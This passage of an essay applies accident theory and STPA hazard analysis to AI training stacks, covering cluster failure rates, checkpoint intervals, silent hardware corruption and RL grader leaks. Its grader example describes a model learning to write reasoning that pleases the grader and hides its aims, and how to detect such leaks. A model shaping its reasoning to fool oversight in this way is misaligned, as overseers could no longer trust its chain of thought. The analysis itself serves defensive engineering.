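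High reliability can also disappear quickly. The submarine USS *Greeneville* hit a Japanese fishing boat in 2001 partly because crew members whose job was to question the captain did not do so. APSF (2003), a patient-safety newsletter, describes the crew's culture as going from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours".

Still, a developer may not need to run its whole company like an aircraft carrier. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, the original carrier studies covered flight operations, not the ship's supply or housing. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program is narrower still. It covers a submarine's hull and the systems needed to recover from flooding, and leaves other hazards to ordinary safety engineering. By 2009, the program had gone 45 years without losing a submarine to hull failure. Leveson and colleagues warn that a company could not copy SUBSAFE directly, because the Navy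 has no competitors and has a strict command structure. But SUBSAFE is stronger evidence than the carriers that an organization can protect one critical function far better than everything around it.

Outsiders would also need a way to tell whether a developer has these habits or only claims to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors look beyond written policies and examine whether staff actively search for hidden faults before those faults cause an incident.

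### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

Systems safety starts from the distinction between reliability and safety, which Leveson and colleagues think both sides overlooked. *Reliability* is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning its neighbors, and it would be safe but unreliable if it never opened.

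NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 even though, according to the investigators' reconstruction, every part met its specification. When the legs unfolded during the descent, their sensors produced a brief false signal, as expected. The software interpreted the signal as a touchdown, as specified, and shut off the engines. Backup leg sensors or a backup computer would not have helped, because neither the original sensors nor the original computer had failed.

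Thomas (2023) describes this in teaching slides as a control loop. A *controller*, here the software, sends commands to the thing it controls and uses *feedback* to maintain a *process model*, its picture of what is going on. The lander's process model was wrong, so a correctly executed command destroyed the lander. The operators at Three Mile Island also had a wrong process model, in their case of the relief valve. In Leveson's theory, accidents happen because nothing adequately enforces the limits a system must stay within, whether or not a part fails.

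Leveson and colleagues accept that redundancy can backfire, but they deny that other safety measures must do the same, and they rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive. Engineers can often remove the hazard, simplify the design, or separate the parts instead. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the handoffs between them, and kept planes far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. On this account, the designers had already loosened the coupling, so air traffic control was never an example of people mastering a tightly coupled system.

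A part's good record in one system can also mislead when the part is reused in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* recounts how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's performance on a military tanker was enough evidence for using it on the 737 MAX, though the subsystem differed in important ways on the new plane. Reusing reward code that worked for an earlier model also assumes that past performance will carry over to a new system.

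### A hazard analysis for a grader

Leveson's theory led to a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for which Leveson and Thomas (2018) wrote a practical handbook. The analysis has four steps, which a small part of a training stack can illustrate. Suppose the developer wants the grader in reinforcement learning to see only the model's final answer.

1. *State the losses, hazards and constraints.* The loss is that the model learns to write reasoning that pleases the grader, so that its chain of thought no longer tells anyone much about its aims. The hazard is a state of the system that could lead there: the grader is receiving reasoning. Turned around, the hazard becomes a constraint. The grader must never receive text it is not meant to score.
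2. *Draw the control structure.* A formatting program takes each attempt, removes the chain of thought, and passes the answer to the grader. The grader's score goes to the software that updates the weights. Above the formatter is an engineer who chooses its settings and should be getting samples of what the grader actually received.
3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* The action here is removing the reasoning, and STPA recognizes four ways for an action to be unsafe:

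| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| **Not provided** | The formatter handles mathematics tasks, but nobody added the step for programming tasks |
| **Wrong or inadequate** | It cuts at the first end-of-reasoning marker, and the model wrote more reasoning after it |
| **Wrong time or order** | A second grader takes its copy before the formatter runs |
| **Stopped too soon or applied too long** | Removal stops at a length limit and the rest of a long chain of thought goes through |

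4. *Work out how each could happen.* The formatter's code may be wrong. It may have bad information, such as a setting left over from an older model that produced no reasoning. Its instruction may get lost on the way, if a later program falls back on a default. Or the formatter may do everything right while the grader fetches the full transcript from a shared log.

The analysis should lead to a design change. The developer could store answers separately and give the grader access only to those, instead of deleting the reasoning from the full text. This would remove most of the scenarios. Engineers could also plant a random string in the reasoning of some test attempts and have the run stop if the string appears in the grader's input. Unlike a test for one particular bug, this check would catch leaks from any of the listed causes and from some that nobody listed.

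Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, turned the results of such an analysis into rules that software can enforce. In their example, a calendar assistant moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment and then tells the user's colleagues why. To prevent this, they derived a rule that the email tool must never receive information the recipient isn't allowed to see, unless the user approves. They wrote a formal model of the assistant and had a program search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rule but none once it was added, and the assistant could still reschedule meetings. A rule about reasoning and graders has the same form. The guarantee applies only to the formal model, though, and depends on every piece of data being labeled correctly. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built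 the program that would enforce the rules on a working assistant.

### How well the method works in practice

Google's experience is the most relevant because it has used STPA on infrastructure like that of a serving stack. An article by its reliability engineers, published by USENIX, describes an outage in 2021. A program called a rightsizer monitored how much computing capacity each internal service used and cut the quotas of those using less than their share. The usage figure it received for one critical service was far too low, so it calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could object, but it sent no notice that a cut was pending. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage.

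The rightsizer worked as its designers intended. Google's engineers say they had focused much more on its calculations than on its inputs, and they have found the same imbalance in other systems. The delay provided the slack Perrow would have prescribed, but it was useless because nobody knew they needed to act.

The engineers report that analyzing some of Google's most complex systems took engineer-weeks each and turned up hundreds of ways things could go wrong. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) says that one of them has spent five years applying these methods to dozens of critical systems. This is a company's account of its own success, and it does not compare STPA with other ways the same engineers could have looked for bugs in the same time. The 2021 example also benefits from hindsight.

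*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that researchers judged the method useful but unsuitable for rapid development, and that developers often lack the expertise to apply it. A few engineer-weeks of analysis cost very little compared with a large training run, so for a frontier developer the bigger obstacles are probably the shortage of expertise and the need to repeat the analysis whenever the design changes.

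*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI developer that uses coding agents internally. Working from published safety frameworks and laws, they found four important jobs that were assigned to nobody, including reporting incidents and deciding when to pause or restrict a system. The documents named who could expand a deployment but not who could shrink it. Companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, but no test of a model would reveal this kind of gap. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and identified more mundane hazards, including model calls that are never logged and results credited to different model versions without anyone noticing.

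A pessimist can reply that an analyst still has to think of the hazard. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would draw different control structures and find different hazards. Starting from losses helps, because the list is much shorter than one of every combination of settings, but someone must also be able to tell when a constraint has been broken. A program can check whether a planted string reached the grader. "Every weight must have the value the update rule specifies" is just as clear a constraint, but checking it fully would mean repeating the calculation on hardware known to be good. Systems safety is therefore much more promising for rules about where data may go than for silent errors in arithmetic.

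### Was the theory measuring anything?

Leveson and colleagues also criticize Perrow's chart. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are in its dangerous corner but have very good safety records, while mining is low on the chart and has always been dangerous. They also cite oil refineries and chemical plants, less fairly, since Perrow considered chemical plants complex and tightly coupled. The chart gives a whole industry one position, although two reactors can have quite different designs. The two axes also aren't really independent, because tighter links between parts help make their interactions complex.

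Perrow acknowledged part of the problem in a footnote, conceding that he might have placed some systems on his chart by their rough accident record and then looked for evidence of complexity and coupling to match. If he did, the chart cannot explain those systems' accident records.

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that the theory applies to only a very small class of accidents, that its terms are badly defined, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. He also argues that later attempts to broaden the theory with ideas about power and group interests replaced it instead of extending it, and that the theory is of little use to policymakers.

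Perrow's defenders can fairly reply to the mining example that the theory predicts only system accidents, and a mine can kill many people without one. Even Leveson and colleagues call his basic point about complexity "obvious and correct". But limiting the theory to system accidents makes it very hard to test. Someone would have to rate systems for complexity and coupling without knowing their history, then compare how many system accidents they had. For a training stack, it would be better to set aside Perrow's chart and measure something definite, such as how long a wrong number takes to spread and how long staff take to notice it.

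### Accidents with known causes

Hopkins (2001) argues in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* that it was not. He blames management, particularly its failure to pass on information. This is a natural reading of the warning memo that never left Babcock & Wilcox.

The Patriot missile failure is a cleaner software example. On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have intercepted it failed to track it. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary arithmetic cannot represent 0.1 exactly, and the computer's 24-bit version was too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, so the error had grown to

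100 × 3,600 × 10 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than 500 meters in that time, and the radar was looking in the wrong place.

According to the US General Accounting Office's 1992 report on the failure, Israeli users had told the Army two weeks earlier that the system lost accuracy after 8 hours of continuous running. The Army warned its units about very long running times but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the computer, which took only a minute or so, would have reset the clock. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

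The Patriot missile failure resembles the accidents Perrow describes, because a rounding error, an incomplete fix and a new pattern of use combined to cause it. The designers had expected batteries to move often and run for only a few hours at a time. Programmers had also put a more accurate time conversion into some parts of the code but not others, as the numerical analyst Robert Skeel pointed out in 1992. If two times had carried the same error, it would have nearly canceled when the program subtracted one from the other, but after the partial fix the errors no longer matched. Still, leaving a battery switched on for four days and checking its clock would have exposed the problem, and users had found it before anyone died.

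The more general reply is that organizations always have unsent memos and vague warnings. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are predisposed to drift toward failure however capable their models become. If poor communication is inevitable, then attributing accidents to management rather than technology does not make them less inevitable. It does change what a developer should do, because a company can fix how it communicates warnings without redesigning its chips.

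In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan and colleagues (2014) sampled 198 user-reported failures in five widely used distributed systems, which store or process data across many machines. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected an error it could have survived but handled it badly. Simple tests of the error-handling code would have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures. Some of that code was empty or held only a programmer's note to finish it later. Most of the 198 failures needed more than one triggering event, as Perrow would expect, but nearly all would occur on three machines or fewer, so engineers would not need a large cluster to find them.

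Simple tests would have missed about 20 of the catastrophic failures in the study. The study also covers only failures that users noticed and engineers diagnosed, and most of the catastrophic ones began with an error the software had detected. Tests of error-handling code will not find a chip that returns a wrong number without reporting an error. But an empty error handler can turn a detected error into a silent one, so some silent faults in a training stack may start as errors that the software did report.

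## Whether a distributed training run is tightly coupled

Engineers have measured how fast a fault spreads through a training run and how long the run can wait for a repair. Their measurements show that a run is tightly coupled within a single step, which leaves no time for anyone to react, but loosely coupled overall, since it can stop for days without harm.

### One training step

In synchronous training, the usual arrangement, each group of chips holds an identical copy of the model, and the groups average their corrections at every step. Each chip in a group holds a slice of the model, so the chips pass partial results to one another while they compute. Chips that hold the same slice in different groups then add up their corrections. One common method is a ring, where each chip receives a running total from one neighbor, adds its own corrections and sends the result to the other. A second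 trip around the ring gives every chip the finished total.

Every group has to wait for the slowest, so roughly

step time = max(t₁, t₂, …, t_N) + exchange + update

where tᵢ is the time group i needs to compute its corrections. If 999 groups need 20 seconds and one needs 30, all thousand take 30. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a single slow GPU (graphics processor) can hold back thousands of others.

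A dead chip is worse, because its group has lost part of the model and the other groups are waiting for numbers that will never arrive. One failed server typically interrupts its whole group, as *SPARe* (2026) explains. The run can't continue without the dead chip, because the usual communication software fixes its list of participants at the start. In the ordinary design, the job stops, the scheduler finds a replacement, and every chip reconnects and reloads the last checkpoint. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that reconnecting alone took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000.

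### More chips, more interruptions

Suppose each chip fails on average once every m hours, independently of the others. N chips then produce N/m failures an hour, and the mean time between failures is

M = m / N

If each chip fails once in five years on average, 16,384 of them would produce a failure about every 2.7 hours. *CPR* (2020) found that production jobs training recommendation models also tended to fail sooner when they used more machines.

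The best-known record of interruptions comes from Llama 3, whose largest version Meta trained on up to 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days, the run was interrupted 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions, and the other 419 came about once every 186 minutes. Faulty GPUs caused 148, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches or cables 35. Meta attributed about 78% of the unplanned interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Only three interruptions required significant work by staff, and automatic tools handled the rest.

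If GPUs were equally reliable everywhere, the number of GPUs multiplied by the time between interruptions would be the same for every run. The table gives this product for Llama 3, a 504-GPU project that *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes, 1,024-GPU jobs at Meta that *TrainMover* (2024) cites, and two larger clusters that Salpekar and colleagues discuss.

| Run | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-years per interruption |
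|---|---|---|---|
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 56.2 hours | 3.2 |
| Meta's smaller jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 0.9 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.8 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 9.5 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, larger cluster | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 3.4 |

(The 2.6 hours come from a rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, assuming eight GPUs per server.) The last column varies tenfold, so the 1/N rule predicts what happens when an operator adds similar chips to a similar cluster, but is a poor guide to how often a different cluster will fail. Even at the same company, the 32,000-GPU record implies a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, while Salpekar and colleagues give a figure of 18 minutes.

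A full restart at this scale takes about 10 minutes. With 18 minutes between failures, the run trains for 8 minutes out of 18, or 44% of the time. With 50 minutes between failures, it would train for 80% of the time. Both percentages leave out the work the run has to repeat after returning to a checkpoint.

Meta's solution was to let the other groups continue when one fails. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, there were 12 groups of 8,192. A group that has failed and restarted copies the current weights from a healthy group while the others train the next step. It contributes zeros to that step's total, and everyone finishes with the same weights. The whole run now stalls for 3 minutes per failure, and 11 of the 12 groups work during the other 7 minutes of the repair. The productive share is therefore

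(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

This calculation is based on one short test, though, not a full training run. To see whether the missing groups would hurt the model, Salpekar and colleagues trained much smaller models on 256 GPUs and deliberately removed groups. The error curves fluctuated slightly and then returned to normal. They call it questionable whether such results carry over to full scale, but almost nobody can afford to run the comparison at that scale.

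Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar arrangement. When some chips failed, the rest continued at about 97% of normal speed, and each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, down from ten minutes or more. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives a comparable figure of 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run.

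ByteDance reached up to 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, partly by replacing machines before diagnosing the fault. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a run hangs, the company's software removes a whole group of eight machines and brings in spares, even though usually only one or two machines are at fault. The percentages can't be used to rank the companies, which measured different runs in different ways. *FailBench* (2026) reports that nobody had published a direct comparison of the recovery methods on the same cluster.

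### How often to save

Checkpoints are what give a training run its slack. Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means losing more work at each failure. Suppose a save holds up the run for C minutes, the run saves every T minutes, and failures come every M minutes on average. Saving then takes a share C/T of the time. A failure is about equally likely at any point between two saves, so it destroys T/2 minutes of work on average, which is a share T/(2M). The total loss is

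L(T) = C/T + T/(2M)

The loss is smallest where the derivative, −C/T² + 1/(2M), equals zero. That gives

T = √(2CM) and L = √(2C/M)

Young published the rule for T in 1974, and *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) explains how Daly later refined it to include recovery time. With a one-minute save and 180 minutes between failures, close to the Llama 3 figure, the best interval is √360, or about 19 minutes. The run then loses about 10.5% of its time, half to saving and half to repeating work. If each restart takes 10 minutes, the run loses another 5.6%, whatever interval the engineers choose.

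Llama 3 lost less than 10% in total, so its saves must have held up the run for less than a minute each. Cutting C from a minute to a second reduces the loss from 10.5% to 1.4%. Wan and colleagues copied the weights to ordinary memory and to other machines while the chips kept calculating, which let them save after every step and lose less than 0.9% of the run's speed.

The exact interval matters less. Saving at three times the optimal interval increases the time lost by only about two thirds, since (1/3 + 3)/2 ≈ 1.67. *From Detection to Recovery* describes training that used roughly this longer interval in two phases and lost 2 to 3% of its time to failures. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same square-root rule and reports saving every 48 minutes when training a model with a trillion weights.

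All of this assumes that failures are detected soon after they happen, an assumption that *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) makes explicit. That holds for crashes, but if a fault changes the weights and nobody notices for three days, a run that saves every 19 minutes will have made about 227 checkpoints with the fault in them. The engineers then have to return to an older checkpoint, if they kept one, and repeat three days of training. Google had a milder version of this problem on earlier runs, when silent data corruption could take many hours to locate and engineers had to repeat many possibly corrupt steps.

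ByteDance's repair times show the same difference. Its system resolved ordinary GPU errors in 93 seconds on average but needed 71 minutes when a run started producing invalid numbers, even though invalid numbers are visible. A training run is therefore tightly coupled over seconds and loosely coupled over hours, if somebody detects the failure within those hours.

### What reinforcement learning adds

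In reinforcement learning, different machines do different jobs. *Samplers* generate attempts at tasks, often inside tool environments where the model can edit files and run programs. *Trainers* update the weights using graders' scores and send the new weights back to the samplers.

Failures are harder to notice in RL post-training than in ordinary pretraining, where an idle chip is suspicious because every chip should be busy at the same time. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a healthy sampler may be idle while it waits for a tool to respond. If the monitoring software reports a problem only when the whole cluster is idle, a network failure in the trainer can go unnoticed for hours, until the last slow attempts finish.

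Recovery is also harder, because a trainer that restarts from an old checkpoint has older weights than the samplers it is supposed to update. Chen and colleagues therefore save a checkpoint after every step, which is practical because a step takes minutes or even hours. They also restart only the part that failed. With faults injected in 10% of steps on 256 GPUs, this kept the run productive more than 80% of the time, compared with 60% when every fault restarted the whole job.

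Some developers deliberately loosen the coupling by letting the trainer proceed before all the attempts are finished. The trainer then learns partly from attempts by an older version of the model, which is one source of the mismatch between the samplers and the trainer.

Recovery can also change what the model learns. Suppose a sampler is interrupted once an hour on average. An answer that takes 5 minutes will finish uninterrupted 92% of the time, but one that takes 50 minutes will do so only 43% of the time. If the software restarts interrupted answers from scratch, too many of the finished ones will be short, and the model will learn to write shorter answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls restarting from scratch "mathematically incorrect" for this reason. DeepSeek's samplers log every token as they produce it, so they can resume an interrupted answer where it stopped.

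This is close to the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind. The hardware fails at an ordinary rate and the recovery code does what its programmer intended, but together they teach the model the wrong habit. DeepSeek's engineers anticipated the problem, so it was not a system accident for them. A team that had not anticipated it would have seen only a run that recovered smoothly from crashes.

A fault in a tool environment can do something similar. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding task with a planted out-of-memory error. The model took the error for part of the task, changed its next action, and never found the real bug. The researchers injected such faults with a probability of 0.5%, but about 9% of attempts had one, which is roughly what independent faults would produce if each attempt involved 19 actions (1 − 0.995¹⁹ ≈ 9%). To repair an attempt properly, the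 software has to restore the conversation, the files and the running programs to the same moment. The paper's system does this, but only for detected failures and only for changes inside the environment.

Training on earlier models' outputs links one run to later ones. In 2026 OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality that had favored metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and a feedback loop in training carried the habit into other modes. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature-words out of its training data, which suggests that the habit spread partly through earlier outputs. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it also had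 the habit. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool telling the model to avoid the topic.

A checkpoint can undo some of these problems:

| What went wrong | Can a checkpoint undo it? |
|---|---|
| The trainer crashed | Yes, apart from the work since the last save |
| A sampler crashed in the middle of an answer | Yes, if the software also logged the tokens |
| A tool environment broke | Yes, if the software saved its files and running programs along with the conversation |
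| The trainer learned from a spoiled attempt or a wrong score | Only if someone notices and still has weights from before the update |
| The model changed something outside its environment, such as a remote database | No |
| A faulty model's outputs entered a later model's training data | No; the developer has to filter the data and perhaps retrain |

The fourth row includes reward bugs, such as a setting that shows the grader the model's reasoning. The old weights are usually still on disk, and the hard part is discovering the bug.

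### A place on Perrow's chart

The coupling in pretraining is less dangerous than its speed suggests. Weights saved to disk don't change when a run stops, whereas a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Any working machine of the right kind can also replace a broken one. Engineers designed all these buffers in advance, which Perrow considered a mark of tight coupling, but the buffers do work for the failures they were meant to handle.

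Pretraining is also fairly linear. Across 19 large ByteDance jobs, removing a machine that automatic checks had flagged fixed 33% of failures, retrying fixed 23%, and reverting to earlier code fixed 9%. About 1% needed an elaborate search in which engineers replayed the job on different sets of machines.

Safeguards cause some unplanned interactions. In Meta's 98,000-GPU test, one group failed and all the GPUs stalled. The sudden drop in activity triggered software meant to smooth out power use, which added 45 seconds to the stall, and a bug in the recovery code added another 45. At ByteDance, a diagnostic program accidentally removed a setting that had locked the GPUs' clock speed, and training slowed. These faults delayed training, but there is no sign that they damaged a model.

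Pretraining is tightly coupled over seconds, like Perrow's example of a dam, and more loosely coupled over hours, closer to his example of a post office. Reinforcement learning is more complex because the model's own attempts, the tools and the graders form feedback loops of the kind Perrow warned about. It is closer to his example of a university, with many unexpected interactions and usually enough time to correct them. That time helps only if people use it. In Google's quota outage, a delay of several weeks did not help because nobody knew that a cut was coming.

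Training runs would become more tightly coupled if clusters grew faster than recovery improved. A run has no slack left once the time between failures is close to the time a restart takes, and a 100,000-GPU run with full restarts is already near that point.

A training run would tolerate failures better if its groups needed one another less often. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) tests a design with more independent groups. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system, the run was still productive 88% of the time. The design also matched ordinary training on quality for a model with 5 billion weights. However, looser designs are more complicated because groups can fall behind and rejoin with out-of-date weights. Williams and Yampolskiy described this trade-off, and the two surprises Meta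 encountered in a single recovery test are a small example of it.

For reinforcement learning, the coupling score depends more on what the model can reach and how soon the next model starts training. If the model could write to systems outside its environment, restoring a checkpoint would not undo those changes. Starting a new model before engineers have explained the last one's odd behavior also couples the two models more tightly, because the new one can inherit that behavior, as GPT-5.5 did with the goblin references.

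## Training errors that raise no alarm

A *silent error* changes the results of a training run without causing a crash, a warning or an obviously wrong measurement. Engineers often call such errors "undetectable", which can mean three things.

- *Not noticed in practice.* An existing measurement showed the fault, but nobody looked at it or understood it.
- *Invisible to the measurements in use.* The usual curves looked normal, but some other affordable test would have shown the fault.
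- *Beyond any feasible test.* No test the developer could afford would have found the fault in time.

Only the third meaning supports Perrow's pessimism. It is also the hardest to document, because confirming that a fault exists requires detecting it. So the evidence has to come from how hard the known faults were to find.

### Chips that return wrong values

In *silent data corruption*, hardware returns a wrong value and does not report it. Most software is written as if a chip either computes correctly or stops. Chips protect their memory with error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit and detect two, but their arithmetic circuits have far less protection.

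*Cores that don't count* (2021) reported that some of Google's processor cores miscalculated despite passing the manufacturer's tests. *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a commentary on the paper, recounts how Google found out. A data-analysis system began giving wrong answers after someone changed a low-level library. The change was correct, but it made servers use some rare instructions more heavily, and a few machines executed those instructions incorrectly. Google found a few bad cores per several thousand machines. One of them made matching mistakes in encryption and decryption, so a test that encrypted and decrypted a message on that core would have passed, but decrypting the message on any other core produced gibberish.

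The same commentary describes a core at Facebook that calculated 1.1⁵² correctly but returned 0 for 1.1⁵³, which is about 156. The software treated the 0 as a file size and skipped the file. Files went missing from a database as a result, but the machine's logs showed no errors.

AI developers found the same problem in their accelerators. Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani (2023), in *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware*, describe a training run at the AI company Adept that produced an invalid number. They restarted it in a mode that fixes the order of every operation, so that healthy chips give identical results each time, but the invalid number came back at a different step on each restart. Then one restart produced no invalid number, only a slightly different loss (the measure of how wrong the model's predictions are). Nobody would have known that this loss was wrong without an exact repeat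 to compare it with. They ran the same job on every machine and found the faulty one within 1,000 seconds.

Elsen and colleagues also worked out which errors can be detected during a run. If a chip miscalculates its correction before the groups average their corrections, every copy of the model receives the same wrong update, so comparing the copies won't reveal the error. It can be found only by repeating the calculation. If the chip makes an error later, while applying the update, its copy differs from the others. The machines can detect this with little computation by comparing checksums, short numbers computed from all the weights, but only if they hold full copies of the model.

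The size of the error depends on which bit is wrong. In the bf16 format, flipping the last bit of the value 0.01 changes it by about 0.6%, which would hardly affect training. Flipping the top bit of its exponent multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, to about 3 × 10³⁶.

### Training on hardware known to be faulty

Many studies of silent data corruption inject artificial errors, but *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used 15 real machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service for this fault. The study paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. A compiler fixed the order of operations, and healthy machines produced bit-identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

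They first compared the two machines after each block of the model's calculation, overwriting the faulty machine's results so that errors could not build up. Three of the 15 machines made no errors in this test, and six made fewer than one per 100 million values. On the worst machine, about 3% of the values in one part of the calculation were wrong. Some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100.

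Next they compared the corrections each machine produced in a single training step. At worst, the error was 5.1% of the size of the true correction.

Finally, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate. In pretraining, the loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily apart. One machine made no errors until step 450, and its weights drifted after that. Most machines drifted at similar rates, although some made vastly more errors than others. Ma and colleagues infer that an error only nudges training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how far the weights then drift.

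They also trained an existing model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models trained on faulty machines were about as accurate as the one trained on the healthy machine, and disagreed with its answers no more often than a model that had seen the training data in a different order. The exception was on a reading-comprehension task, where the healthy machine's model scored 91% and one faulty machine's model scored zero. The faulty machine's loss had jumped near the end of training, leaving no time to recover. Two other machines had similar jumps on that task earlier in training and recovered.

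These results are reassuring about most faults, but they come from short runs on single machines. In a large run, averaging across machines would dilute one machine's errors, but a longer run would give a rare error more chances to do damage. All 15 machines had already failed a test, so the sample includes only faults that existing tests can find.

Studies with planted errors help explain why the damage varies so much. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that some errors looked like harmless noise, while others caused brief jumps in the loss or lasting differences in the weights. The location of an error also matters. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found lasting effects from errors in the part of the model that determines which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one. For errors in calculating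 the corrections, location mattered less than the numerical range of the corrections.

### How many faulty chips tests miss

The most detailed production records come from two ByteDance papers published in July 2026. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked calculations during 35 million GPU-hours of real training jobs and found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, and the other 15 would have gone unnoticed without these checks.

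That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Google estimated one every week or two while training Gemini. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption, but that count excludes any corruption that did not interrupt the run.

Testing GPUs before a run misses many faulty ones. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostic tests, which take hours, on eight machines known to be faulty, and the tests caught two. An earlier ByteDance paper had reported that such tests caught about 70%. Lei and colleagues attribute the difference to the strict tests the eight machines had already passed before entering the cluster. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance and reported that synthetic tests miss more than 60%.

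Many faults are hard to detect because they appear only with particular operations and values. A GPU may multiply most numbers correctly and fail in one range. Faults can also develop as hardware ages. Only a quarter of the faults Zheng and colleagues studied appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year after deployment. The vendor's analysis suggests that long, heavy use changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Temperatures, clock speeds and ECC counts on the defective GPUs looked normal.

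Measuring more closely can make a faulty machine produce fewer errors. When Zheng and colleagues added code to record intermediate results, two defective GPUs made fewer errors, probably because the recording changed the timing. Ma and colleagues tested a machine that made errors at every step when they compared results once per step, but very few when they compared more often.

Then there is the cost of reproducing a rare fault. If a defective GPU makes an error in a share p of replays of the same work, it takes 1/p replays on average to see one. Zheng and colleagues estimated the computing cost of finding a single defective GPU this way:

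| Share of replays with an error | Replays needed on average | Cost, as a share of a full training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 29% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 290% |

After the average number of replays needed to see an error, there is still a 37% chance of having seen none. The rarest observed fault appeared in one replay in 100 million. By the same scaling, finding it would take about 29,000 training runs.

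Testing for faults like that before a run is infeasible. Checking during the run is more promising, because training itself produces the values that trigger the fault. Lei and colleagues' checks slowed training by only 0.86%, partly because they covered just a sample of some operations. The checks still missed at least one faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model they did not cover, and Lei and colleagues say they cannot rule out others. A developer could repeat every calculation on separate chips, but that would roughly double the cost of the run.

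Hardware faults therefore fall under all three meanings. When a fault makes the loss jump and engineers blame software, the evidence is on the screen but the fault goes unnoticed in practice. The measurements in use could not detect most of the ByteDance incidents. No feasible test before a run can catch the rarest faults, and some may be beyond any feasible test at all. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) calls the corruption that nobody counts the most damaging kind, which is possible, but the available counts cannot show it.

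### An average of averages

Software faults are usually easier to reproduce, but they can also persist for a long time. One long-lasting fault affected *gradient accumulation*, a way of training on batches too large for a chip's memory. The software splits the batch, computes a correction for each part, adds the corrections and updates the weights once. Four parts of eight examples each should have the same effect as one batch of 32.

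In October 2024, Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) announced that common training software got this wrong. Suppose one part contains 10 tokens with a total loss of 20, and the other contains 90 tokens with a total loss of 90. The average loss per token is 2 in the first part and 1 in the second. The faulty software averaged those two averages:

(20/10 + 90/90) / 2 = 1.5

The correct calculation divides the total loss by the total number of tokens:

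(20 + 90) / (10 + 90) = 1.1

The fault affects the corrections as well as the reported loss. Each token in the short part counts nine times as much as a token in the long part, so the model learns too much from short texts.

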